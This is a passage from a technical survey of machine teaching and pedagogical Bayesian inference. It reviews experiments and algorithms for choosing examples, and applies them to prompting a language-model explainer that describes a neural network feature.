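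$$\frac{3/5}{3/5 + 3/11} = \frac{11}{16} \approx 0.69.$$

The text about savings is now evidence against "the word *return*", because a teacher with that broad concept in mind would probably have shown the text about the village instead. With $\alpha = 2$ the same round gives 0.79. With $\alpha = 0$ it gives 0.6, the same value as the size principle.

Further rounds raise the belief slowly, to 0.77 after two rounds, 0.92 after ten and about 0.99 after a hundred, and it converges to 1. The table also gives the learner's belief in the narrowest concept when the teacher shows text a.

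| Learner | Belief in {a, b} after seeing b | Belief in {a} after seeing a |
|---|---|---|
| Checks consistency only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Applies the size principle | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Assumes a helpful teacher, one round | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Assumes a helpful teacher, ten rounds | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Assumes a helpful teacher, in the limit | 1 | 1 |

In the limit, each text stands for exactly one concept. Only text a can teach {a}, so a comes to mean {a}. That leaves b as the clear choice for {a, b} and c for {a, b, c}, so each concept is taught by the example at its outer edge. Starting instead with a size-principle learner gives 0.73 after one round and the same limit.

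*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure with a table that has a row for each set of examples and a column for each concept. If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, and so are all sets of examples, the learner's step divides each row by its sum and the teacher's step divides each column by its sum. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) proves that a form of this repeated rescaling, known as Sinkhorn scaling, also solves the problem when the priors are unequal.

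Yang and colleagues measure success by the probability that the learner infers the concept the teacher meant, averaged over all concepts. For the three texts, this is 45% when the teacher picks examples at random from the concept and the learner only checks which concepts fit them. It approaches 100% as the teacher and learner keep reasoning about each other.

How much a learner gains by assuming the teacher is helpful depends on how the concepts overlap. Suppose the concepts are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any single positive example fits two of them equally well, and a helpful teacher has no reason to prefer one member of a concept to the other, so the learner's belief in each of the two stays at 1/2 however many rounds of reasoning it does. The assumption is most useful when the rival descriptions are broader or narrower versions of the target, as many rivals to "*return* in financial text"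 are.

The result also depends on the learner's starting assumption. If the learner begins by assuming that the teacher picks among the three texts regardless of the concept, every belief stays at 1/3. Both equations also hold if text a means {a, b, c} and text c means {a}, although the teacher would then be presenting text c, the village, as a text on which the feature fires when it does not. The procedure avoids such arrangements if the learner starts by assuming that the teacher shows only true examples.

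### Whether people choose and read examples this way

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. The first was a "rectangle game" with 73 undergraduates. In the teaching part, 18 of them saw a rectangle on a board and clicked on points to help someone else find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. According to the model, the best positive examples are opposite corners and the best negative examples lie just outside the boundary. Adjusted for area, 87% of the positive examples were in the corners, and 97% of the negative examples were in the band nearest the boundary.

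In the learning part, participants saw points and drew the rectangle they inferred. Those who believed a teacher had picked two positive points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, and those who had picked their own points did not. With one positive and one negative point, only people who had played the teacher beforehand placed the positive point in a corner. The comparison with self-chosen points is not quite clean, because those participants saw different points and were also told something different about how the points were chosen.

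A learner needs six examples to identify a rectangle with certainty, by Goldman and Kearns's count for boxes, but a learner who trusts the teacher to choose helpful examples can make a strong guess from two.

The second experiment separated the examples from the story. The concept was a "widget", a made-up object containing a line. The 27 widgets had lines between 8 and 22 mm long, most near the middle of that range. When 28 people each picked three widgets to teach the distribution, nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long. Random sampling would mostly give three medium ones.

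The researchers then showed three widgets to each of 84 other people. Some saw a set that a teacher had picked and others saw a random set. Independently of that, the researchers told some that a teacher had picked the widgets and others that the set was random. Everyone then rated how likely it was that lines from 1 to 28 mm belonged to widgets. The same kind of set led to narrower judgements when people believed that a teacher had chosen it, and the effect was statistically clear. The four groups came out in the order that the model predicts:

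| Widgets | Story | Breadth of generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's choice | "Random" | Broadest |
| Random | "Random" | Second |
| Teacher's choice | "Teacher" | Third |
| Random | "Teacher" | Narrowest |

People in the last group treated a chance cluster of medium lines as if someone had chosen it to show the concept's range. This result is the most relevant to network features, because a person looking at a feature's strongest examples could easily make the same mistake.

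The third experiment used causal structures among three variables. A teacher ran two tests, switching on one variable each time, and a learner saw which others came on. Teachers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher for all three structures. Some of the evidence was ambiguous. For example, if a teacher switches on the same variable twice and everything comes on both times, that variable might cause the other two directly, or cause one that then causes the other. People who believed a teacher had chosen the tests leaned towards direct causation, since someone teaching a chain would have tested the middle variable as well. When the outcomes were surprising, only the people who had taught first drew the predicted conclusions. Learners may therefore assume that examples were chosen to help them less automatically than the equations imply.

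The best negative example changes if learners can misperceive examples. Shafto and colleagues reanalyse an older experiment by Avrahami and colleagues in which the items varied gradually in size and angle, and were hard to tell apart near the boundary. Teachers preferred positive examples and avoided examples near the boundary. The pedagogical model produces a similar pattern when the learner's perception is noisy. Likewise, a close negative for a feature should probably differ obviously from an activating text.

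Assuming that examples were chosen to help can also discourage a learner from exploring. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching limits the hypotheses children consider, "for better and for worse". In their experiments, preschool children explored less after a knowledgeable teacher's demonstration, but not after the same demonstration by someone who did not seem knowledgeable. The children apparently reasoned that a teacher who knew of anything else worth showing would have shown it.

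### Demonstrations and written rules

Ho and colleagues extended the model from examples to actions. In their version, a learner watches someone move through a grid and infers which squares that person finds rewarding. Someone who is only doing the task takes an efficient route, while someone demonstrating it should prefer a route that rules out the other possible goals, even if it is longer.

In one experiment with 59 people, the researchers told about half of them to reach a goal and the rest to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the three goals, the model predicts a particular route. Participants who were showing used it on 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. In a second experiment, some colours of tile were safe and stepping on others lost points. People who were showing made detours through safe colours and sometimes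 looped back and forth across them, which an efficient planner would never do. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards learned better from these demonstrations than from ordinary ones, so well-chosen examples can help even a learner that, like this algorithm, does not assume anyone is trying to help it.

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, studied rules closer to the kind an explainer writes. They asked 40 people, and kept data from 39, to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", by writing matching and non-matching strings. People gave between 1 and 13 examples per rule and mislabelled 6.6% of them. Their negatives were usually near misses, and often small edits of a positive they had just written, such as 1234A after 12345. Most groups of related strings began with a positive. In the rectangle game, people put negatives near the boundary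 but not near the positives. Pairing a positive with a similar negative may matter more when a concept has many parts and any of them could be the one that counts.

Ouyang and Frank then compared two Bayesian learners on these examples. One assumed that the strings were chosen at random and labelled correctly, and the other assumed that a helpful teacher chose them. The second learner did at least as well at every setting and sometimes much better, in one case giving the right rule a probability of 0.8 when the first gave it 0.25. The two did equally well at $\alpha = 1$. This is a small demonstration, since each learner only had to choose among three candidate rules. Ouyang and Frank also warn that labelling errors might do more harm to a learner that expects help.

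Ouyang and Frank also gave the strings to new people and asked them to guess the rule. Some concluded that the five digits had to be in increasing order. People often write 12345 as a typical five-digit string, so a reader can mistake the order for part of the rule. A feature's strongest examples contain many such coincidences, which nobody has removed.

### Cooperative teaching sets and the rule against codes

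Learning theorists have a version of the same idea without probabilities. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011), Zilles, Lange and colleagues consider the earlier class of singletons and the empty concept, which has teaching dimension $n$. They point out that a learner who trusts the teacher would guess the empty concept after one negative example, because a helpful teacher would have shown the one positive example if the target were a singleton.

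*Recursive teaching* turns this into a procedure in which the teacher removes the easiest concepts and repeats the process on the rest. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set the teacher needs along the way. Every singleton needs one example, so the singletons go first. The empty concept is then alone in its class and needs no examples, so the dimension falls from $n$ to 1.

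The same reasoning helps with the claim that a feature "fires nowhere else". Suppose each rival hypothesis is the target plus one extra text, with one rival for every text outside the target. The teacher can convey any rival by showing its extra text as a positive example. Once those rivals are set aside, the teacher needs no examples to convey the target. In effect, the learner assumes there are no exceptions unless the teacher shows one. That is reasonable if the teacher would have shown one, but a program that displays only a feature's strongest examples would leave out any exception with a weak activation.

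Conjunctions also take fewer examples to teach. Zilles and colleagues describe a learner who sees two positive examples, 0100 and 0111, where each digit records whether a property is present. The learner should conclude that the first property must be absent and the second present, because a helpful teacher would have varied them if they did not matter. Two positives are enough for any such conjunction, however many properties there are. In the earlier four-text table for the "return" feature, the question about the fund and the sentence about bondholders would then be enough without the two non-activating texts.

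In *preference-based teaching*, the learner has an order of preference over concepts and picks the most preferred one that fits the examples. The teacher only has to rule out concepts that the learner does not rank below the target. A learner that prefers the empty concept to every singleton needs no examples for the empty concept and one example for each singleton. A preference for smaller concepts is a strict form of the size principle.

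Once the learner may rely on the teacher's choices, the two could also use a prearranged code of the kind that Goldman and Kearns's definition excludes. Theorists call this a *coding trick*, or collusion, and disagree about how to rule it out. Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996 that the learner must still find the target if someone adds more correctly labelled examples to the teacher's set. Zilles and colleagues propose that reordering the inputs or the concepts, or swapping an input's two labels, should change the teacher's choices in the same way and have no other effect.

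A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and each concept labels every input at or above some cut-off "yes" and the rest "no". In the scheme that Zilles and colleagues call subset teaching, the teacher can convey a cut-off of 2 by showing that 1 is a "no", and a cut-off of 3 by showing that 3 is a "yes". Neither choice depends on an arbitrary order, so the scheme passes their test. But both examples are true of both cut-offs, so a learner who sees them together cannot tell which cut-off the teacher meant, and the scheme fails Goldman and Mathias's test. Recursive teaching passes both tests.

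*Non-clashing teaching*, the scheme in the earlier example of arcs on a ring, forbids any two concepts to clash, which is exactly what Goldman and Mathias's rule requires. Two concepts clash if each is consistent with the other's teaching set. Combining those two sets would then give examples true of both concepts, and the learner would have to give two answers at once. If no two concepts clash, at most one concept fits the examples and has its whole teaching set among them, so the learner can safely name that one. The class of singletons and the empty concept again needs only one example per concept.

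Codes are a practical worry when the teacher and the learner are both neural networks. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained a teacher network to pick examples and a student network to infer concepts from them. When they trained the two together, the networks developed a code: the student learned rectangles from two points that had no clear relation to the rectangle. When they first trained the student on random points from inside rectangles, and then trained a teacher for that fixed student, the teacher learned to give points close to opposite corners. Extra rounds of alternating training did not make the examples easier for people to interpret.

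Training an explainer together with a program that picks its examples would carry the same risk. The two could score well by using some irrelevant detail of the chosen texts as a code for the description, and a person reading those texts would not see why the description followed. Freezing the explainer before training the program, as Milli and colleagues did with the student, is a simple precaution.

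### Reading a feature's strongest examples as a lesson

A program that shows a feature's strongest examples picks them by activation, not to rule out rival descriptions. Suppose that in the world of three texts the feature fires on {a, b}, and the program shows text a because its activation is highest. A learner who assumes that a was chosen to help it gives the correct concept a belief of only 0.25 after one round, and gives 0.63 to "*return* in text about paying investors". More rounds push the belief in the correct concept towards zero. The learner reasons that a teacher would have shown the savings text if the feature fired on it, but the program left that text out because its activation was 2.3, below the 9.1 of text a.

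Suppose text a would have the highest activation whichever of the three descriptions is right. The program would then show a in every case, so the learner should stay at 1/3 for each description. The size principle is wrong here as well, because the text is not a random draw. In real cases the strongest examples carry some information, because the three descriptions would rarely share the same peak. But they mostly show where the feature is strongest and give little information about where it stops.

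Assuming that examples were chosen to help can correct descriptions that are too broad, but it can also produce ones that are too narrow. For example, a learner who sees three strong examples, all financial, may reason that a teacher of "the word *return*" would have varied the topic, and so correctly reject that description as too broad. The same reasoning also leads the learner to add "about paying investors", which is wrong. Kim and colleagues' *Missed Context* errors are descriptions that are too broad, which is weak evidence that language-model explainers do not apply the size principle with much force. It is weak because an explainer may also write a short, general description simply because it tends to write short ones.

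If examples are drawn at random from all the texts on which a feature fires, the size principle still applies, but the learner can't justify the stronger conclusions that come from assuming a helpful teacher. Those conclusions are justified only if someone chose the examples to separate the target from its rivals and the learner knows this. In the widget experiment, people who saw a teacher's choices but believed them to be random generalised the most broadly. A pipeline should therefore probably tell the explainer how it chose the examples, whether it picked them to be helpful or picked the strongest ones.

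Whether a language model would use that information is uncertain. Recent work on language models and teaching mostly looks at related questions. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) made language models the teachers. Each model saw the path an imagined learner took through a network of points with rewards, then revealed one connection to help the learner do better. A Bayesian teacher who works out which connections the learner is missing fitted most models' choices better than simple rules such as pointing to the largest rewards. For seven of the models, the pattern of easy and hard cases correlated with people's at 0.76 or more.

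People taught better after first marking the connections that the learner probably did not know. Models marked these connections sensibly when given the same exercise, but their later teaching did not reliably improve, and some taught worse. Even a model that chooses examples well for a learner may not interpret examples as chosen to help it when it is the learner.

*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) comes closer to the learner's side. It has a model translate a text, then shows it either a teacher's deliberate correction or the teacher's own translation, revealed by accident. The test measures how differently the model revises its translation in the two cases. A further level varies the teacher's motives and asks the model to judge them. These tests concern whether a model trusts advice, which is a different problem from inferring a concept from labelled examples.

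No published experiment seems to have given a language model the same examples of a concept with different accounts of who picked them, then measured how broadly it generalizes. The widget experiment could serve as a template. A researcher would give an explainer a fixed set of activating texts and describe them as random, as the strongest, or as chosen by a teacher. The researcher would then compare the resulting descriptions on sensitivity (the share of activating texts a description catches) and specificity (the share of non-activating texts it excludes). If the descriptions did not change, the explainer would be ignoring how the examples were picked, and it could not use pedagogical reasoning to learn from fewer examples. The teacher would then have to rule out broad descriptions by showing non-activating texts.

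## Choosing examples when the learner is not fully known

A teacher who wants to rule out wrong descriptions of a feature has to guess which ones the explainer might write. Teaching dimension takes the list of hypotheses as given, and the pedagogical equations also need the learner's belief in each one, but nobody has the list or the beliefs for a language model. Researchers in machine teaching have tried two approaches to this problem. One is to choose the best examples for a rough model of the learner. The other is to test the learner between examples and respond to its mistakes.

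### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Zhu and colleagues fit most of the field into one problem. The teacher looks for the set of examples $D$ that solves

$$\min_{D,\,\hat{\theta}} \ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat{\theta}) + \eta \, \text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\theta} = \text{MachineLearning}(D).$$

$\hat{\theta}$ is what the learner concludes from $D$ by its own fitting rule. The risk measures how unsatisfactory the teacher finds that conclusion, the cost measures the burden of the examples, and $\eta$ sets how much the cost matters. For a feature, $D$ is the set of labelled texts in the explainer's prompt and $\hat{\theta}$ is the description it writes. The risk could be the share of test texts for which a scorer using that description makes a wrong prediction. Zhu and colleagues allow this kind of risk, which is convenient because it doesn't require a correct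 description to compare with. The cost could be the length of the prompt.

The problem is nested, or *bilevel*, because the constraint is itself a learning problem. To judge a set of examples, the teacher must first work out what the learner would conclude from them. This takes one line of arithmetic for a learner looking for a cut-off, but for a language model it means running the explainer and then the scorer. A pool of 1,000 texts contains about 8 trillion sets of five, so trying them all is impractical. Even simple versions of the problem are as hard as set cover.

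In the two constrained versions, the teacher can either limit the risk and minimise the cost, or limit the cost and minimise the risk. The first version gives the teaching dimension when the cost is the number of examples and the learner must identify the target exactly. An explainer prompt with room for 40 texts fits the second version because it limits the number of examples.

The effort term can change which examples are best. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, returns to the cut-off on a line, but with a learner who has trouble telling similar items apart. If the two examples are a distance $\epsilon$ apart, the total of risk and effort is $\log \epsilon + c/\epsilon$, where $c$ reflects how poor the learner's perception is. The total is smallest at $\epsilon = c$, so the teacher should not bring the pair closer than $c$. In another of Zhu's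 examples, the effort each item takes outweighs its benefit, so the best choice is not to teach at all.

The nested problem is much easier with some learners. A learner estimating a bell curve, for example, uses only the number of examples, their sum and the sum of their squares. Zhu first solves for the best totals and then looks for examples that produce them. If the best totals are three examples, a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5, the teacher can use 0, 1 and 2. This shortcut probably doesn't extend to an explainer, because the explainer's description can depend on any word in the texts.

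### Greedy selection on the "return" feature

A simpler approach is to list the likely rivals, guess how likely the explainer is to believe each one, and keep choosing the text that removes the most belief in rivals. Suppose the teacher's guesses for the invented "return" feature, in per cent, are:

- "*return* in financial text" (the target): 15
- "the word *return*": 30
- "any financial text": 20
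- "*return* in text about paying investors": 15
- "*return* used as a verb in financial text": 10
- "verbs of going back": 10

For each candidate text, the teacher checks whether the feature fires and which rivals predicted wrongly. The text's score is the total weight of those rivals. The teacher shows the text with the highest score, crosses out the rivals that were wrong about it, and scores the remaining texts again.

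| Text | Fires | Rivals it contradicts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company will return cash to shareholders this year | yes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investors expect the fund to return 8 per cent | yes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank promised to return capital to bondholders | yes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The return on savings accounts barely moved | yes | "*return* in text about paying investors", "*return* used as a verb in financial text", "verbs of going back" | 35 | 25 (chosen) | |
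| They return to the village every summer | no | "the word *return*", "verbs of going back" | 40 (chosen) | | |
| The bank raised its dividend in March | no | "any financial text" | 20 | 20 | 20 (chosen) |
| The choir sang until midnight | no | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The village sentence comes first because it removes 40 points of weight. The savings sentence then removes 25 points instead of 35, because the village sentence has already ruled out "verbs of going back", but that is still more than the dividend sentence would remove. After the dividend sentence, no rival is left. If the learner discards contradicted rivals and redistributes its belief among the remaining candidates, its belief in the target rises from 15% to 25%, then 43%, then 100%.

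The three texts with the highest activations score zero in every round. Like all activating texts, they can't contradict the broader rivals. They don't contradict the narrower ones either, because all three use "return" as a verb in a sentence about paying investors. The choir sentence also scores zero, because every rival correctly predicts that the feature will not fire on it.

A text's score can fall but never rise as the teacher shows more examples. This property, called *submodularity*, is why the greedy rule works well. If some set of $k$ texts would remove every rival, at least one of them removes at least $1/k$ of the remaining weight. The greedy rule picks a text that removes at least as much, so after $n$ rounds at most a share $(1 - 1/k)^n$ of the original weight is left. With 50 equally likely rivals and a smallest set of three texts, less than one rival's weight is left after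 ten rounds, so no rivals remain. In general, the rule needs at most about $k \ln m$ texts for $m$ equally likely rivals, which is the standard guarantee for set cover.

The guarantee covers only the rival descriptions on the list, and it relies on the explainer never returning to a description that an example has contradicted.

### Learners who switch at random

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, drop the assumption that learners discard a contradicted hypothesis for good. They wanted to train online workers to label images. In their model, a worker holds one hypothesis at a time and keeps it as long as the examples agree with it. When an example contradicts it, the worker jumps at random to a hypothesis, favouring those that fit the examples so far. After a set of examples $A$, the probability that the worker holds hypothesis $h$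 is

$$P(h \mid A) \propto P_0(h) \prod_{x \in A \,:\, h \text{ mislabels } x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha |h(x)|}}.$$

$P_0(h)$ is the probability that the worker starts with $h$, $|h(x)|$ is how confidently $h$ labels the item $x$, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the worker reacts to mistakes. With $\alpha = 2$, a hypothesis that mislabels an item with confidence 1 keeps 12% of its weight, and one that mislabels it with confidence 0.1 keeps 45%. As $\alpha$ grows, the worker becomes a version-space learner.

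Singla and colleagues' teaching algorithm, STRICT, is greedy like the procedure above, but an example reduces a rival's weight without deleting it, and each rival counts in proportion to the share of items it mislabels. Nearly correct rivals therefore have little influence on which examples it chooses. It stops when the worker's expected error is guaranteed to be below a tolerance $\epsilon$.

To bring the error down to a tolerance $\epsilon$, STRICT needs at most $\ln \frac{1}{P_0(h^*)\,\epsilon}$ times as many examples as the smallest set that would bring it down to $P_0(h^*)\,\epsilon/2$, where $h^*$ is the target. If the tolerance is 5% and a worker starts with a 10% belief in the target, that is at most about 5.3 times the number needed to reach an error of 0.25%.

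Weighting rivals by their error can mislead a teacher when the feature rarely fires. Suppose a feature fires on "return" only in financial texts, and a pool of 10,000 texts has 100 that are financial, 50 that contain "return", and five that are both. "The word *return*" is wrong on 45 texts and "any financial text" is wrong on 95, so each has an error below 1%. A teacher who tolerates 5% error would see no need to rule out either. A low error is informative only if the pool contains a good share of activating texts and close negatives.

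STRICT still needs a list of hypotheses, and Singla and colleagues had to build one for each of their image tasks. For telling butterflies from moths, they asked 60 workers to label 160 images. They then used software to place the images on a two-dimensional map and estimate the line each worker seemed to be using to separate the two groups. The list contained 15 of these lines, plus the line that best separated the true classes. For spotting an endangered woodpecker, they listed 339 simple rules over 13 visual attributes such as crown colour. The remaining task used synthetic insects so they could set the true rule themselves.

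An interpretability pipeline could copy the butterfly method by asking the explainer for, say, fifty descriptions based on the same activating texts and weighting each one by how often it appears. The list would contain mistakes that this explainer actually makes, though it could still miss rare ones.

Singla and colleagues compared STRICT with random examples and with a set-cover teacher, which assumes that learners never return to a contradicted hypothesis. The insect task had 780 workers, the butterfly task 300 and the woodpecker task 520. Workers guessed the answer for each image before learning it, then took a test without feedback. Those taught by STRICT made fewer errors than untaught workers in all three tasks ($p < 0.001$ for insects and woodpeckers, $p = 0.01$ for butterflies).

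The lead over the other two teachers, set cover and random examples, was less certain. In the insect task it was significant at the 0.05 level against both. In the woodpecker task it was significant against the set-cover teacher ($p = 0.002$) but not against random examples ($p = 0.07$). Singla and colleagues report a lead in the butterfly task without a significance test. Random examples are already quite informative when half the pool is positive, but a feature's explainer rarely gets a pool like that.

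The set-cover teacher starts with hard examples, while STRICT moves from easy ones to harder ones. An easy example is one that wrong hypotheses mislabel with confidence, so under the formula it removes more weight from them. The order doesn't affect the final probabilities, but starting with easy examples helps a teacher who stops early. In simulations, STRICT did about as well with a wrong value of $\alpha$ between 1 and 5 as with the true one, which is useful because nobody knows the $\alpha$ of a real learner.

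### Examples with explanations

A teacher can also point out which part of an example matters. *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets* (Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) extends STRICT to cover this with an algorithm called NOTES. The learner has an attention function, which picks the attributes to look at, and a decision function, which turns those attributes into a label. Each example comes with its label and the attributes that justify it. An attention function loses weight when it picks the wrong attributes, and a decision function loses weight when it gives the wrong label for the right attributes.

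NOTES tracks the two kinds of mistake separately by pairing each wrong attention function with the true decision function, and each wrong decision function with the true attention function. Each pair's weight is its prior probability times its error, and the algorithm picks the example that removes the most weight. With 20 functions of each kind, there are 400 combinations but only 38 such pairs. The guarantee has the same form as STRICT's, and NOTES reduces to STRICT if the learner already knows where to look. Chen and colleagues prove that for some problems the best teaching with labels alone is arbitrarily worse than the best teaching with explanations.

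The crowd results are much weaker than the theory. Chen and colleagues ran five studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with about 30 people for each teaching strategy. Participants saw 5 to 12 teaching images, and in the NOTES group arrows pointed to the relevant body parts. NOTES was among the top two strategies on average in every study, but this is weak evidence because each study compared only three. The gain was smaller than with simulated learners. Chen and colleagues think this was partly because some workers were careless and partly because the hypotheses in their model didn't match the ones people held. In one task, people had trouble seeing the small size differences that the explanations highlighted.

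The token marks in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues are a partial explanation of this kind, since they show where the feature fires but not which other words made it fire. In "The return on savings accounts barely moved", the mark is on "return", but "savings accounts" makes the text financial. An explanation in the sense of Chen and colleagues would include both. The teacher could look for the unmarked words that matter by replacing words one at a time and checking whether the activation disappears.

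### Estimating a Bayesian learner's beliefs by sampling

The pedagogical model needs the learner's belief in the target for every possible set of examples. This was easy with three texts and three descriptions, but the calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger models. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, estimate it by sampling instead. Their teacher chooses data $x$ for a target $\lambda$ with probability

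$$p_T(x \mid \lambda) \propto \frac{\ell_L(x \mid \lambda)}{m_L(x)},$$

where $\ell_L(x \mid \lambda)$ is the probability of the data under the target and $m_L(x)$ is its average probability over everything the learner considers possible. Good examples are therefore likely under the target and unlikely under its rivals. The denominator is the expensive part.

The test case is a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The teacher knows the topics and picks documents to convey them. To compute the denominator exactly, the teacher would have to sum over every way of assigning the words to topics. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ assignments for two five-word documents and three topics, and about $10^{78}$ for a single 60-word document and 20 topics.

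Eaves and Shafto estimate the sum from a sample of assignments. If the teacher picks assignments uniformly at random, most are very improbable and add almost nothing to the sum. They instead use sequential importance sampling, which assigns the words one at a time, gives each a topic that is plausible given the words before it, and then corrects for having favoured plausible assignments. In the small case, where they could check the exact answer, 1,000 samples drawn this way were as informative as about 891 ideal ones, compared with 239 for uniform sampling. About 1,000 samples were enough to estimate the sum for the 60-word document to within 5%. Pseudo-marginal sampling then lets the teacher generate new documents using these estimates in place of exact values.

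They applied the method to plot summaries of the 1,000 top films on the Internet Movie Database, using a 16-topic model. The best summary for teaching the war topic was that of *Apocalypse Now*. The two summaries with the highest likelihood, after an adjustment for length, were those of *The Celebration* and *Mr. Nobody*, both dramas unrelated to war. In separate simulations, documents chosen by the teacher gave a learner a more accurate picture of three topics than random documents did, but the advantage had mostly disappeared by the fourth document.

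The similarity in direction between a summary's word counts and the target topic takes much less computation than the teaching probability. The two measures agreed closely for the war topic, with a correlation of 0.93 in absolute value, and less closely across all 16 topics, at 0.69. Eaves and Shafto suggest using similarity to narrow down the candidates, then running the full calculation on those that remain. They say their method can't yet handle book-length texts.

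Sampling could approximate this calculation for an explainer too. A program could give the explainer a candidate set of texts, collect twenty descriptions, and count how many let a scorer predict the feature accurately. That fraction would serve as an estimate of the learner's belief in the target. Trying every text in a pool of 1,000 for one slot in the prompt would take 20,000 descriptions, so a faster filter would have to narrow the pool first. The result would apply only to that explainer with that prompt.

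### A learner whose hypotheses nobody can list

Zhu and colleagues distinguish learners by how much the teacher knows about them. The teacher knows the learning rule and every setting of a *clearbox* learner. The teacher knows the general method of a *graybox* learner but not all its settings. With a *blackbox* learner, the teacher can only supply examples and see how well the learner does.

A teacher that guesses wrong about a graybox learner can teach it the wrong thing. For example, ridge regression shrinks a slope by an amount that depends on a setting $\lambda$. Suppose the teacher wants to teach a slope of 1 and believes that $\lambda = 1$. It can show the point $x = 1$, $y = 2$, which would give a slope of 1. If $\lambda$ is really 2, the learner ends up with a slope of 2/3. The teacher could avoid this by asking the learner for a prediction after a few examples and using the answer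 to correct its estimate of $\lambda$.

Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, build a teacher of this kind for online workers. The teacher asks the worker to label each item before revealing the answer, estimates the worker's current idea of the concept, and uses that estimate to choose the next item. The model includes forgetting, so recent examples count for more than old ones.

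Language models are closer to a black box. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues study a learner whose hypothesis class the teacher doesn't know. They assume only that the learner's current hypothesis agrees with every example it has seen, and ask how well a teacher can do with and without feedback.

Without feedback from the learner, a teacher that doesn't know how the learner works may have to show every item. In one construction, each learner looks at just one property of an item and places a cut-off on it. The items (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) are labelled "yes", and their negatives (−1, −2, −3), (−2, −1, −3) and (−2, −3, −1) are labelled "no". If the teacher knows that the learner looks at the second property, it can show just (2, 1, 3) and its negative, which are the closest items to the true cut-off of 0 on that property. If it doesn't know which property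 the learner looks at, it has to show all six. If it left out (2, 1, 3), for example, a learner looking at the second property would only see "yes" items with values of 2 and 3 there, so it could put the cut-off at 1.5 and get the missing item wrong.

With $k$ properties, two examples would be enough to teach a known learner, but an unknown learner requires all $2k$. The same problem arises with text, where the closest negative example for an explainer that attends to topic may be uninformative for one that attends to grammar.

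Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that, for some constructed worst-case classes, a teacher without feedback can do no better than random examples. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the pool can be a random sample of roughly $d/\epsilon$ items, which is enough that any hypothesis right on all of them is probably wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of everything else. A teacher who has to show the whole pool is then showing random examples. Outside the worst case, a teacher who correctly guesses a few likely rival hypotheses can still do much better than random examples, as the greedy example did.

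With feedback the teacher can do far better. The algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues works like this:

1. Give each of the $m$ items in the pool a weight of $1/m$. Draw a random threshold for each item from an exponential distribution with rate $\ln(N/\delta)$, where $N$ is an upper bound on the number of hypotheses and $\delta$ is an acceptable chance of failure.
2. Ask the learner for its current hypothesis and test it on every item in the pool. If it makes no mistakes, stop.
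3. If it does make mistakes, and their total weight is below 1, double the weight of every item it got wrong. Show the learner any item whose weight passes its threshold for the first time, along with the correct label.
4. Repeat step 3 until the total weight of the mistakes is at least 1. Then go back to step 2.

If several successive hypotheses get an item wrong, its weight doubles many times, so the learner will probably see it. Every wrong hypothesis must make a mistake on at least one item of the best teaching set, or that set would not rule it out. Each round of doubling therefore doubles the weight of at least one of the $t$ items in that set. Each of these weights starts at $1/m$ and never exceeds 2, so there can be at most $t \log_2(2m)$ rounds. Once the items a hypothesis gets wrong have a total weight of 1, the chance that the learner has seen none of them is at most $\delta/N$.

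The expected number of examples is at most $(1 + t \log_2 2m) \ln(N/\delta)$. With a best set of $t = 4$ texts, a pool of $m = 10^6$ texts, $N = 10^6$ possible hypotheses and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 1,370 examples. A teacher without feedback might need all million. The teacher needs only a rough idea of $N$, because raising it from a million to a trillion less than doubles the bound.

In practice the algorithm can use far fewer examples than the bound allows. Dasgupta and colleagues used it to shrink training sets for ordinary classifiers. An SVM trained on all 4,000 points of one artificial set relied on 123 of them to place its boundary. In five batches, the algorithm found 19 points that gave nearly the same accuracy. On a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it needed 4,445.

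### What the black-box result means for an explainer

The algorithm doesn't need a list of rivals in advance, because the learner's mistakes reveal them. Suppose an explainer's first description of the "return" feature is "the word *return*". A scorer applies it to the whole pool and gets the village sentence and many others wrong. The algorithm doubles the weights of those sentences and adds a few of them to the prompt as non-activating examples. The explainer's next attempt might be "*return* in text about paying investors", which misses the savings sentence, so the algorithm adds that sentence too. Nobody has to foresee either mistake, because the program needs only the feature's activations and the scorer's predictions.

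The program compares the description with the feature on texts already in the pool, unlike an agent that has to think up its own test inputs.

Two of the conditions behind the guarantee may not hold for a language model. The learner must agree with every example it has seen, but an explainer can write a description that contradicts an example in its own prompt. The program would have to check each description against the shown examples and ask for another if they disagree. The class must also contain the target. If a feature responds to a mixture of unrelated inputs, there may be no description that makes zero mistakes, and the loop would go on until it had shown most of the pool. The experiments avoided this by stopping when accuracy was within 0.01 of that of a classifier trained on all the data. A pipeline could stop after several rounds without improvement.

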